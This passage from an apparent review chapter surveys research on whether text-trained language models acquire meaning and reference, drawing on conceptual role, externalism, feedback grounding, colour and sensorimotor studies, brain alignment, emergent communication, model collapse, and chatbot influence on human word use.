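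### Meaning as conceptual role

The octopus knows the conceptual roles of the colour words before it comes ashore. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that conceptual role is a large part of what people mean by meaning, and that language models probably capture important aspects of it. Meaning can't consist only of reference, since people understand "unicorn" although unicorns don't exist, and "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" differ in meaning although they refer to the same man. On this view, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings, as they have begun to do, because its training data and objective don't settle the question.

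Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that a model could learn relations among expressions from form, but regard these relations as a sort of deep syntax that leaves out the main purpose of language, conveying intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, also reject an account of meaning based only on relations between concepts. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

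The philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth shows that a word's conceptual role does not settle what it refers to. Twin Earth is like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water" but referred to different liquids. No amount of text from either planet would have revealed the difference. This gap is real, but it affected the speakers as much as it would any model, and they understood each other well enough.

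Of the senses of meaning, co-adaptation helps a text-only learner most with conceptual role, because writing shows how the categories in an inherited vocabulary connect. Such a learner may still miss connections that nobody writes down. Two learners can agree on every inference that appears in text and still apply a word differently to a new case, because each then relies on its own inductive biases. People share these biases with one another, but a model has to learn from examples how people extend words.

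### Reference inherited from a community

Even if models learn only relations among words, their words might refer to things because of where the words came from. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend this possibility in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student who reads the same sentence in a very short article and sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but the student has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

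Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel better, but he still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Likewise, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech". These examples illustrate externalism, the view that facts outside the speaker's mind help determine what a word refers to. The name "Peano" in a model's training text goes back to Peano, just as it does in Luke's article. If the model counts as a member of the community, its word "Peano" also refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it counts as a member.

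Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn to connect words with things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the connection exists. Luke can refer to Peano even though he could not pick him out of a photograph, and a model whose word "coconut" refers to coconuts might likewise be unable to recognise one.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history can't determine its reference by itself. The history of "water" leads back to H₂O, but every sample of H₂O also contains oxygen, so the history leads back to oxygen too. Something else must explain why "water" doesn't mean oxygen. This kind of externalism draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, in which each person who learns a name intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If such intentions are necessary, a model's words can refer only if the model can have them.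 Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that the intention need only be the implicit kind that a small child has, and that critics should not hold models to a higher standard.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the externalist argument only for a narrow range of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds. Koch defends the causal view of reference for the same two types of word. It is much less clear what the history of the word "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model has no obvious location. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

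Baggio and Murphy also reject the view behind externalism. They hold that people, not words, refer to things, and that Luke's message differs from the ants' tracks because a reader suspects an intention behind the message but not behind the tracks. But they see a practical problem with denying that a model's words refer to anything. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could not call the biography's mistakes false. They suggest that the character a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, might count as a member of the community.

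Mandelkern and Linzen also ask about a model trained only on photographs of ant tracks that accidentally spelled out English sentences. It could be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. Their account would imply that only the second model's words refer, although no test of the models' answers could tell the two apart. A model inherits reference in this sense from its training data, so whether its words refer tells us little about what it has learned.

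For this kind of reference, a model doesn't need to share human biases. The connection between a word and its referent passes from speaker to speaker through cultural transmission, and a model's training text was written by people who had already inherited it. A model therefore benefits from a language's history without having taken part in it. This works better for names and words for kinds than for words such as "here", which speakers have to connect to the situation each time they use them.

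### Human feedback as grounding

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form combined with other data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. One of their examples is a set of dialogues with notes on whether each succeeded. Training on human feedback comes close to this. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) compare such training to the feedback children get when an adult nods at what they said or asks what they meant.

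Suppose a diner types "The soup is cold" to a restaurant's assistant, and a rater prefers the reply "I'll have them bring a hot bowl" to "Glad you like it". The rating connects the words with something outside the text, which is what the rater thinks the diner wants. It records the diner's intention only indirectly, because the rater is usually not the diner and may have guessed wrong. It also contains no information about what cold soup feels like.

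Each choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes. That is tiny next to trillions of words, but Michael's argument suggests that a little grounding can teach a learner a lot once it has the structure. Raters can teach a model which of its existing responses serve people's purposes, but they can't show it a coconut by preferring one paragraph about coconuts to another.

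Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues offer some evidence that feedback changes how models use language. They asked two versions of GPT-3, one with feedback training and one without, to continue sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often make mistakes here because the nearest noun is plural. Across nine types of sentence, the scores of the version without feedback training did not correlate with people's scores (−0.04), while the other version's did (0.86). The version with feedback training had also become less accurate. When a singular subject was followed by a phrase like "with the cats", it was right only 28% of the time, compared with 97% for the version without.

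The researchers suspect that the errors were already in the training text and that raters unknowingly favoured them, so that feedback strengthened a tendency the model already had. Their experiment can't establish this, because OpenAI had not published every difference between the two versions, and because the test came with instructions, which a model trained only to predict text may follow badly. Subject-verb agreement is also a matter of form, so we can learn little about meaning from the results.

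Feedback therefore supplies part of what Bender and Koller said was missing, namely some information about intended meaning but hardly any about reference. Other kinds of training supply more of what was missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools. Pictures with captions connect words to visible things, and a model that trains by running code receives the inputs and outputs that were missing from the Java example.

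Languages changed to fit the children learning them, but in feedback training developers change the model to suit people who already speak the language. Raters can pass on shared human preferences this way, such as a taste for long answers, without putting them into words.

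## What models trained on text have recovered about the world

Where people have recorded how things look, sound or feel, researchers can measure how much of this trained models have learned from text. For example, a model that has never seen a colour may still treat "orange" as more like "red" than like "blue".

### Three colours as an example

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and a program can calculate how far apart two lists are. People can rate how different two colours look, for example from 0 to 10. The table gives invented figures for three colours.

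| Pair | How different people find them | Distance between the words in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and orange | 3 | 0.3 |
| Red and blue | 8 | 0.7 |
| Orange and blue | 9 | 0.8 |

The two scales have different units, so researchers usually compare the order of the pairs, which is the same here. This method is called representational similarity analysis. Three colours are too few to prove anything, because shuffling their names in the model gives only six arrangements, and one of them would match by luck. Ten colours have more than 3.6 million arrangements, so a lucky match is much less likely.

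A second method fits a simple map from the model's numbers to human perception. Suppose people rate the lightness of blue as 30, red as 50 and orange as 75, and one of the model's numbers is 1 for blue, 2.2 for red and 4 for orange. A straight line through blue and orange predicts 48 for red, which is close. Leaving red out of the fit matters because real models have thousands of numbers for each word, enough to fit any three colours exactly.

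Researchers also need a control, because if the map did just as well with the wrong names, the match would not be evidence about the model. If they swap the names "red" and "orange" and fit the line again, it predicts a lightness of 142.5 for red, which is off the scale.

Both methods test whether a model has learned the relations among colours, which are part of their conceptual role. They don't test whether it could recognise a colour or identify which shade someone meant on a particular occasion. Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling applies to identifying the shade.

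### Early tests of colour and direction

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) used both methods to compare language models' representations of colour words with a colour space based on human perception. The models had recovered part of the structure of that space from text. They thought a complete match unlikely because people use colour words for more than naming colours.

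In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something new after a few examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes their colour test. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 colour names from one part of the spectrum, along with their RGB codes, which tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to show. The model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. The true figure may be higher, since the scoring counted "wine" as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

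Web pages contain many colour codes, so the model could have memorised some of the pairs. Patel and Pavlick therefore ran a version that moved every colour to a new code but kept the relations between colours. Memorised pairs are useless in this version, but knowing that orange lies between red and yellow still helps.

The experiment on directions used a small grid of text characters, where the position of one character showed, for example, left or right. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that models given examples of only some directions could also handle new grids and related directions missing from the examples. They also think the colour results suggest that a model's colour words have nearly the same geometry as the RGB codes. These experiments resemble Michael's story of the octopus that comes ashore.

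### Senses and movement

Colour is a small part of what people know about things. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on 18 features of about 4,442 words. Seven features, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of different body parts. For example, people had rated how much they experience a "flower" by smelling and how much through actions of the torso.

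Four models rated the words under the same instructions as the human volunteers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were pre-trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on both text and images. On most of the first seven features, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 on pleasantness. The correlations were significantly lower for the senses and for movement.

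People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Pre-trained on | Other features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
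| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached this standard on any sense or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often, which would be another case of reporting bias, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The overall pattern remained when they controlled for how concrete each word was.

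Pavlick (2023) argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that if a text-only model and a grounded one represent a concept in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for that concept. Here the models did differ. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features whose human ratings correlate with ratings for vision. This correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

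However, images can't explain all of GPT-4's improvement. On taste, GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another, by 2.79 standard deviations. For GPT-4, the gap was only 0.05. Ratings for taste have almost no correlation with ratings for vision, and pictures don't contain flavours. GPT-4's size or other changes in its training probably helped too, but OpenAI has published too little to separate the causes.

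Leading models that learned only from text are also becoming rarer. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) reports that half of Grok 4's training compute was used for reinforcement learning.

A model may also have information that it doesn't use when asked for a rating. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images as well as text, on 11 human ratings for each of 2,358 English words, or about 26,000 numbers. On a test set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words, so the benefit extended beyond the words and language in its training data.

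A small amount of grounding again seems to have helped a lot, though part of the gain may come from learning how people use the rating scale. A version trained on questions and answers about the same features improved only slightly at giving ratings.

Rating scales can also make models look more human than they are, because the researchers have already chosen which properties matter. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models freely listed the properties of abstract concepts, and their answers differed from people's much more than their ratings did. The study also found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside two Gemma 3 models. Such information can evidently be present in a model without much influencing what it writes.

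### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour largely from what others say. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what adults blind from birth knew about the appearance of animals. The blind adults largely agreed with sighted adults about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

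Kim, Bedny and others reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But the two groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. Both thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they gave similar explanations.

Reporting bias may explain the missing facts. Large language models had learned most such facts by 2022, but from far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. A model can therefore identify the typical colours of objects better than a blind person can, although neither has seen them.

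Blind people's understanding of colour shows that people can learn how colour works without seeing it. It doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn this, because blind people have other senses and can ask what a word means. They also have human brains, so they may extend words to new cases as sighted speakers do.

### Shared experience or a shared world

Two explanations could account for what text-only models have recovered. The first is that people's use of words encodes their shared experience. The psychologist Max Louwerse has long argued for this view. In 2009 he and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of the 50 largest cities in the United States from newspaper text alone. The journalists knew which cities were near each other, and nearby cities tended to appear in similar contexts, so the estimates correlated with the cities' real latitudes and longitudes.

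Taniguchi and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which each sentence m is a sample from a distribution that depends on everyone's experience:

m ~ q(m | what each person has perceived and done).

A language model learns only p(m), the overall probability of each sentence. To do this well, it has to model the results of a process in which many people perceived things, acted and agreed on words. Taniguchi and colleagues call language a collective world model because no single writer has all the experience that went into it.

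The second explanation gives the world a larger role. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as language models and vision models grow, the two kinds of model measure the distances between items in more similar ways. It proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

Their proposed mechanism depends on how often events occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives the formula, known as pointwise mutual information:

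PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Suppose soup appears in 10% of scenes, spoons in 10%, and both in 4%. If they appeared independently, they would occur together in 1% of scenes. They occur together four times as often as that, so their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A network could learn the same figure from photographs or from descriptions if both recorded the scenes equally faithfully. Text often doesn't record scenes faithfully. For example, it mentions black sheep more often than their actual numbers would predict.

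The evidence for convergence is also disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears on only one measure, which checks whether two networks give an item the same nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) and concludes that some of the similarity may arise because larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. For example, a search for the best match between the layers of two networks compares 144 pairs if each network has 12 layers, and 2,304 if each has 48.

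*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data become similar, but not that they converge on reality. The probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so it is unclear what the networks' representations would be converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If a network responds the same way to tomatoes and some red apples, its response might stand for tomatoes, with occasional mistakes, or for round red things.

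To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where human experience differs from the physical world. The three colours are one such case. Red light has a wavelength of about 650 nanometres, orange about 600 and blue about 470, so red and blue are furthest apart in wavelength. But people see hues as a circle in which purple connects blue with red, so blue is further from orange than from red. A text-only model that also put orange and blue furthest apart would have learned something about human vision that a list of wavelengths doesn't contain.

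Abdou and colleagues found a match with a colour space based on human perception, which favours the first explanation. However, Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement from how often colours appear near one another in photographs. That result can't settle the matter either, because engineers design cameras for human eyes and people choose what to photograph.

A better test would use data that people did not select, such as recordings from a robot that wanders at random with a camera sensitive to ultraviolet light. If a network trained on these recordings arrived at the same structure as a text-only model, the world would be the more likely cause of the match. Researchers could also train models on text from communities with very different experiences. If text encodes what a community has experienced, these models should differ in the same ways as the people do.

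The results on movement already provide a little evidence that a model's knowledge comes through what people say. Everyone moves under the same physical laws, yet text-only models do worst on what people seldom describe. The two explanations are compatible, though, because the world shapes the experiences people write about.

### Comparisons with brain activity

If better models represent reality more accurately, and brains also represent reality, then better models should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) checks this prediction against 25 brain-scan studies and finds support for it. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text, a model processes the same text, and researchers fit a map from the model's internal activity to the people's brain activity. They then test whether the map predicts brain activity for new words.

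Many of these studies look at the brain's language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this network from the systems for reasoning and perception. A match with the language network suggests that a model processes language somewhat as people do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model knows what the world is like.

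Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that models and brains are closely similar, in that both spread information about a word across many units and use context to predict what comes next. In one study they describe, pairs of epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains talked freely, and the internal activity of GPT-2 helped to predict the activity of both brains. Information about each word appeared in the speaker's brain just before the word was spoken and in the listener's brain just after.

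Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that such a match doesn't show that brains use the same algorithm as a transformer. They claim only that both have arrived at a similar format for representing language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists some differences. Brains predict up to eight words ahead. The predictions of larger models fit human reading times worse, which is evidence that models don't simply become more like brains as they grow.

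A match between a model and brain activity may also have less interesting causes. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, cite studies in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well, and others in which shuffling the words reduced the match only modestly. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, found that stricter controls could explain the apparent matches in the data he analysed. But Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that the correlations survive several changes of method. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares models with recordings of people's brain waves and eye movements, and reports that the components that best match these recordings are not the ones that do the computing.

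Researchers also lack an agreed account of how the brain processes language. Murphy (2026) writes that the dominant models have been "slowly disintegrating for many years". Vision researchers can check whether the layers of a network correspond to known stages in the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that without similar knowledge about language, nobody can tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

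Fodor and colleagues designed a more demanding test. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, many of which used nearly the same words in different roles. For example, they could swap the cameraman and the director in "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". They then compared how similar pairs of sentences were in brain activity, in several models and in the judgement of a separate group of people. When they included all pairs, every main type of model correlated positively with the brain data. The table covers only the 918 pairs with similar words.

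| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings labelled by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a sentence's meaning as the brain does. The ranking supports this, but even the best model explains only about 0.5% of the variation in brain activity. People's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, so the scans may not have captured much of what people understood. The best model also relied on GPT-4 to label who did what, so a transformer had identified the roles correctly. GPT-4's direct ratings of the sentence pairs had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than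 any model in the table.

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both results can be true. In four language models, the overall similarity of two sentences did not reflect whether the same person was acting in both or the roles were reversed. But some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words, tracked the roles reliably. Comparing overall distances can therefore miss something a model has learned, whether researchers compare the model with brain scans or with people's ratings of colours.

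## What languages become when models help to shape them

Language models have had to learn languages that people shaped. Researchers have also studied how a language changes to suit artificial learners. Much of this work is in emergent communication, a field in which artificial agents invent their own signals to solve a shared task.

### Networks and their language changing together

In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) let both the language and its learners change. In their game, one small neural network, the sender, gets a picture of a shape, such as a small red circle in the top left corner, and produces a message of up to five symbols from an alphabet of four. A second network, the receiver, has to use the message to pick out the picture from a set of four pictures. The symbols mean nothing at first. Training adjusts both networks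 to make the right choice more likely.

Each population had 16 senders and 16 receivers, which played in random pairs. Every 5,000 training steps, the researchers replaced a quarter of each group. The replacements created two loops:

- In the cultural loop, newcomers had the same design as everyone else but random weights. They had to learn the language from the networks that remained, which favoured languages that newcomers could learn quickly.
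- In the architectural loop, newcomers got a slightly altered copy of the most successful network's design. They inherited its wiring but still had to learn the language.

Some populations had only the cultural loop, while the co-evolving ones had both. Success meant doing well early in life, so selection favoured designs that learned fast.

All the populations learned to play the game almost perfectly. The co-evolving networks learned faster, agreed more on what to call each picture and had more structured languages. In one example, the senders began with 11 messages for the same picture and ended with two.

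To separate the contributions of the loops, the researchers froze a trained sender and had new receivers learn from it. Receivers of the standard design learned faster and did better with a sender from the cultural loop than with one that had trained with a single partner. But this was true only if the researchers had been removing the worst networks, since removing the oldest or random ones did not make the language easier to learn. The evolved designs also helped by themselves, since new pairs that used them outperformed new pairs of the standard design. Receivers did best when they had an evolved design and learned a language from the co-evolving population.

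Part of that advantage may have a simpler cause. The populations with only the cultural loop used a standard recurrent design, while the others drew their designs from a different family. Dagan and colleagues also did not test evolved receivers on another population's language, where they should lose some of their advantage if they are specifically suited to their own. Without that test, the result could come from a good learner and a good language that are not specially suited to each other.

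The pictures and the task in this game stayed the same throughout, unlike the arbitrary features of language in the earlier simulations of genes. A design that learned quickly therefore remained useful even when the messages changed.

### Why invented codes look unlike human languages

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Networks that invent a code usually use the full message length for common and rare meanings alike. Galke and Raviv explain that longer messages give the receiver more information, and the sender isn't penalized for their length. With an alphabet of four symbols, a one-symbol message can distinguish four meanings, while a five-symbol message can distinguish 4⁵, or 1,024.

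Researchers restored the human pattern, in which frequent meanings get shorter messages, by making senders "lazy" and receivers "impatient". They penalised long messages and had receivers try to identify the meaning as early as possible.

Other traits of human language required different pressures. Compositional structure does not reliably emerge in these codes. The most dependable way to produce it is to reset some of the networks periodically, so that new learners must learn the code. Larger groups of people create more systematic languages than smaller groups, but larger groups of networks did so only when the networks differed from one another or took turns as sender and receiver. A few traits appeared without such pressures, including the trade-off between fixed word order and endings that mark who did what.

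These experiments show that a pressure can produce a trait in networks, which makes that pressure a plausible cause of the same trait in people. They do not prove that it is the cause, because the researchers knew which trait they wanted and could keep adjusting the game until it appeared.

Training in these games often passes the receiver's error back through the message, which gives the sender a signal for how to change each symbol. Human speakers get no such signal. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, compared senders trained this way with senders that learned only whether the receiver succeeded. The sender saw worked examples of a rule for changing coloured grids, such as rotating a grid and then recolouring it. It sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, and the receiver had to apply the rule to a new grid. On three-step rules that never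 occurred in training, pairs with the error signal got the whole grid right 19.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for pairs trained on reward alone.

The two kinds of training produced different codes. In a test with 239 types of puzzle, senders trained with rewards used about 50 messages for them all, and a program could identify the type from the message only 9% of the time. Messages from senders trained with the error signal clustered by puzzle type, and the program was right 42% of the time.

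Reward-trained pairs did well only if they practised one-step rules first. When they trained on rules of every length at once, the senders drifted towards a single message for everything, and success on the new rules fell to 2.3%. This state sustains itself because the receiver learns to ignore messages that carry no information, and then no change of message can earn a reward. Adding a training term that favoured different messages for different examples raised success to 15.0%.

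Capone compares this collapse with what happened when chains of people passed on an alien language. The number of words fell from 27 to between two and five, or to about 16 when the researchers filtered out ambiguous labels. The mechanisms differ, as Capone acknowledges, and the networks never collapsed with a second set of rules. Capone tried four explanations, but none predicted which sets of rules were at risk.

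### Artificial languages in the hands of language models

Language models have already learned from human text when they start such a game. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two copies of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, communicate in an artificial language. The language described 27 scenes, each showing one, two or three identical shapes, with three possible shapes and three possible colours. Each copy of the model got random labels for 15 of the scenes in its prompt. The two then took turns labelling a scene for the other to identify. Whenever a copy produced a new label, the program replaced the old one in the prompt, so the vocabulary could change although the model's weights did not.

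The copies succeeded about 70% of the time in the first round and 75% by the fourth, compared with 25% for guessing. Their labels also became more structured. In the most structured language, "pepi" stood for two and "pitite" for three, and "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape. But "ginupepi" was the label for that pair in all three colours, so a listener could not have told the colours apart. The labels also grew longer over the rounds, whereas people's labels usually get shorter.

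The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations, in which each new pair learned from the previous pair's labels. After one generation, the labels were much easier for the model to reproduce. But they kept getting longer and more ambiguous, and communication did not improve. The number of different labels for the 27 scenes also fell, from about 19 to about 14.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the long labels to a lack of pressure on memory, since the whole vocabulary is in the model's prompt. The loss of labels may be partly due to their always taking the most probable continuation, which made a label that had appeared twice more likely to appear again. Some of the structure also comes from the researchers' selection, because they passed on only the vocabulary with the highest structure score.

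A second study, *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), added people to the game, comparing 15 pairs of people, 15 mixed pairs of a person and a model, and 15 pairs of models. After practice, people could reproduce only about 10% of the original labels exactly, compared with 45% for the model. Even so, pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the last. Mixed pairs managed 66%, even without any preparation for playing with each other. The researchers told the 15 people in mixed pairs that their partner was human, and nine believed it.

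People produced different labels for 84% of the scenes on average, compared with 62% for models. People's labels were also shorter, and the order of their parts varied more. Some people repeated a label to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. In most of these respects, the languages of mixed pairs were closer to people's than to models'. In all three groups, pairs with more structured languages tended to communicate better.

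When people and models shaped a language together, it mostly came to suit the people. This is probably because the model can work with any label in its prompt, while a person has to remember it. The labels that survive would then be the ones people can remember. The experiment used one model and sessions of about 70 minutes, so it can't show whether this would continue over generations.

### Ten generations of model output

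The same process can affect real languages when developers train models on text that other models wrote. Repeating this many times tends to make the output narrower and worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat it as a case of iterated learning and ask which parts of a language disappear first.

They used two models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, and repeated three steps for ten generations:

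1. Have the current model write 50,000 passages.
2. Keep all of them, or keep 70% chosen either at random or for quality.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the passages that remain.

When each new learner starts from the original model, all learners have the same biases, as in the Bayesian chains, and only the text passes from one generation to the next.

Common and regular forms survived best. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions or "It was the soup that was cold", lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical patterns, such as a plain subject, verb and object. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third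 generation, but "went" lasted almost to the end. German and Turkish also became more regular.

The researchers also measured how closely similar sentence structures went with similar meanings. Text by people scored 0.43.

| Text passed on by Llama 2 | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| All passages, from very regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
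| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose and then fell. Keeping a random 70% gave nearly the same final result, 0.33, so the quality filter did not preserve structure just by shrinking the sample. Guo and colleagues compare this filter to the need to communicate, which kept the languages in human laboratory experiments from degenerating. Their filter tested, for example, whether another language model could answer questions from a passage. That model had learned from human text, so the filter may have worked partly by bringing human standards back into the chain.

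Chains of Bayesian samplers converge on the prior, so the end of such a chain might reflect the model's own biases. The two unfiltered chains ended close together despite their different starting texts, but their scores had not settled, so their final texts may not be a reliable guide to those biases. With ordinary starting text, the score was still falling, from 0.38 in the seventh generation to 0.31 in the tenth.

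The settings for generating text also make common forms more common. The researchers used a "temperature" of 0.8, which makes probable words even more probable, and discarded the least likely continuations once the others added up to 95%. Suppose a model chooses between two verb forms with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At this temperature, the rarer form appears only 6% of the time. If the next model learned that rate exactly, the temperature would reduce it to about 3%, and the cut-off would then remove it. A form can therefore vanish in two generations even if the learner has no bias against it. Real models do not copy their data so exactly, but Guo and colleagues confirmed that the temperature affects how fast the changes happen.

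Any biases the chains reveal are those of a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. The order in which forms disappeared closely matched a curve from research on people, but the model may have learned that pattern from English. To isolate the biases of the network design, researchers would have to start each generation from random weights. The chains also received no new human text, whereas developers can keep adding it to their training data.

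### Chatbot words in human speech

People now read a great deal of text by chatbots, and they may learn from it too. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the study to April 2026. They measured which words ChatGPT favours by having it edit texts people had written. "Delve" came out at or near the top, along with words such as "showcase" and "meticulous". They then looked for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes. A program had screened the episodes for unscripted conversation, since a scripted host might be reading out ChatGPT's words.

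A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. The researchers therefore compared each word with a weighted combination of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, choosing the weights so that the combination matched the word's trend before the release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison in the second year after the release. The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts and only 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

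Other words also became more common. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose more than their comparisons predicted, 13 of them clearly so. The effect was absent when the researchers repeated the test using various earlier dates for ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT probably had not merely picked up words that were already spreading. Something else that happened around the same time could have contributed, however.

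An experiment with 496 people directly tested whether a chatbot's choice of words changes people's own. They played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. In their own spoken descriptions, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other synonym 17%. After three minutes of other tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

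The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes, about as much as they do from one another. Together with the timing in the podcasts, this is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk, but it does not show how the words reached them. A podcast host may have got "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot had helped to write, or from a colleague who had read such an article.

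The change was also partly temporary. "Delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then many people had heard that the word was a sign of AI writing and may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common than before.

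### Is writing becoming more alike?

If many people take their words from the same few models, their writing could become less varied. Controlled studies support this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote more similar essays when a model helped them. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that styles converge even when writers use models from different companies.

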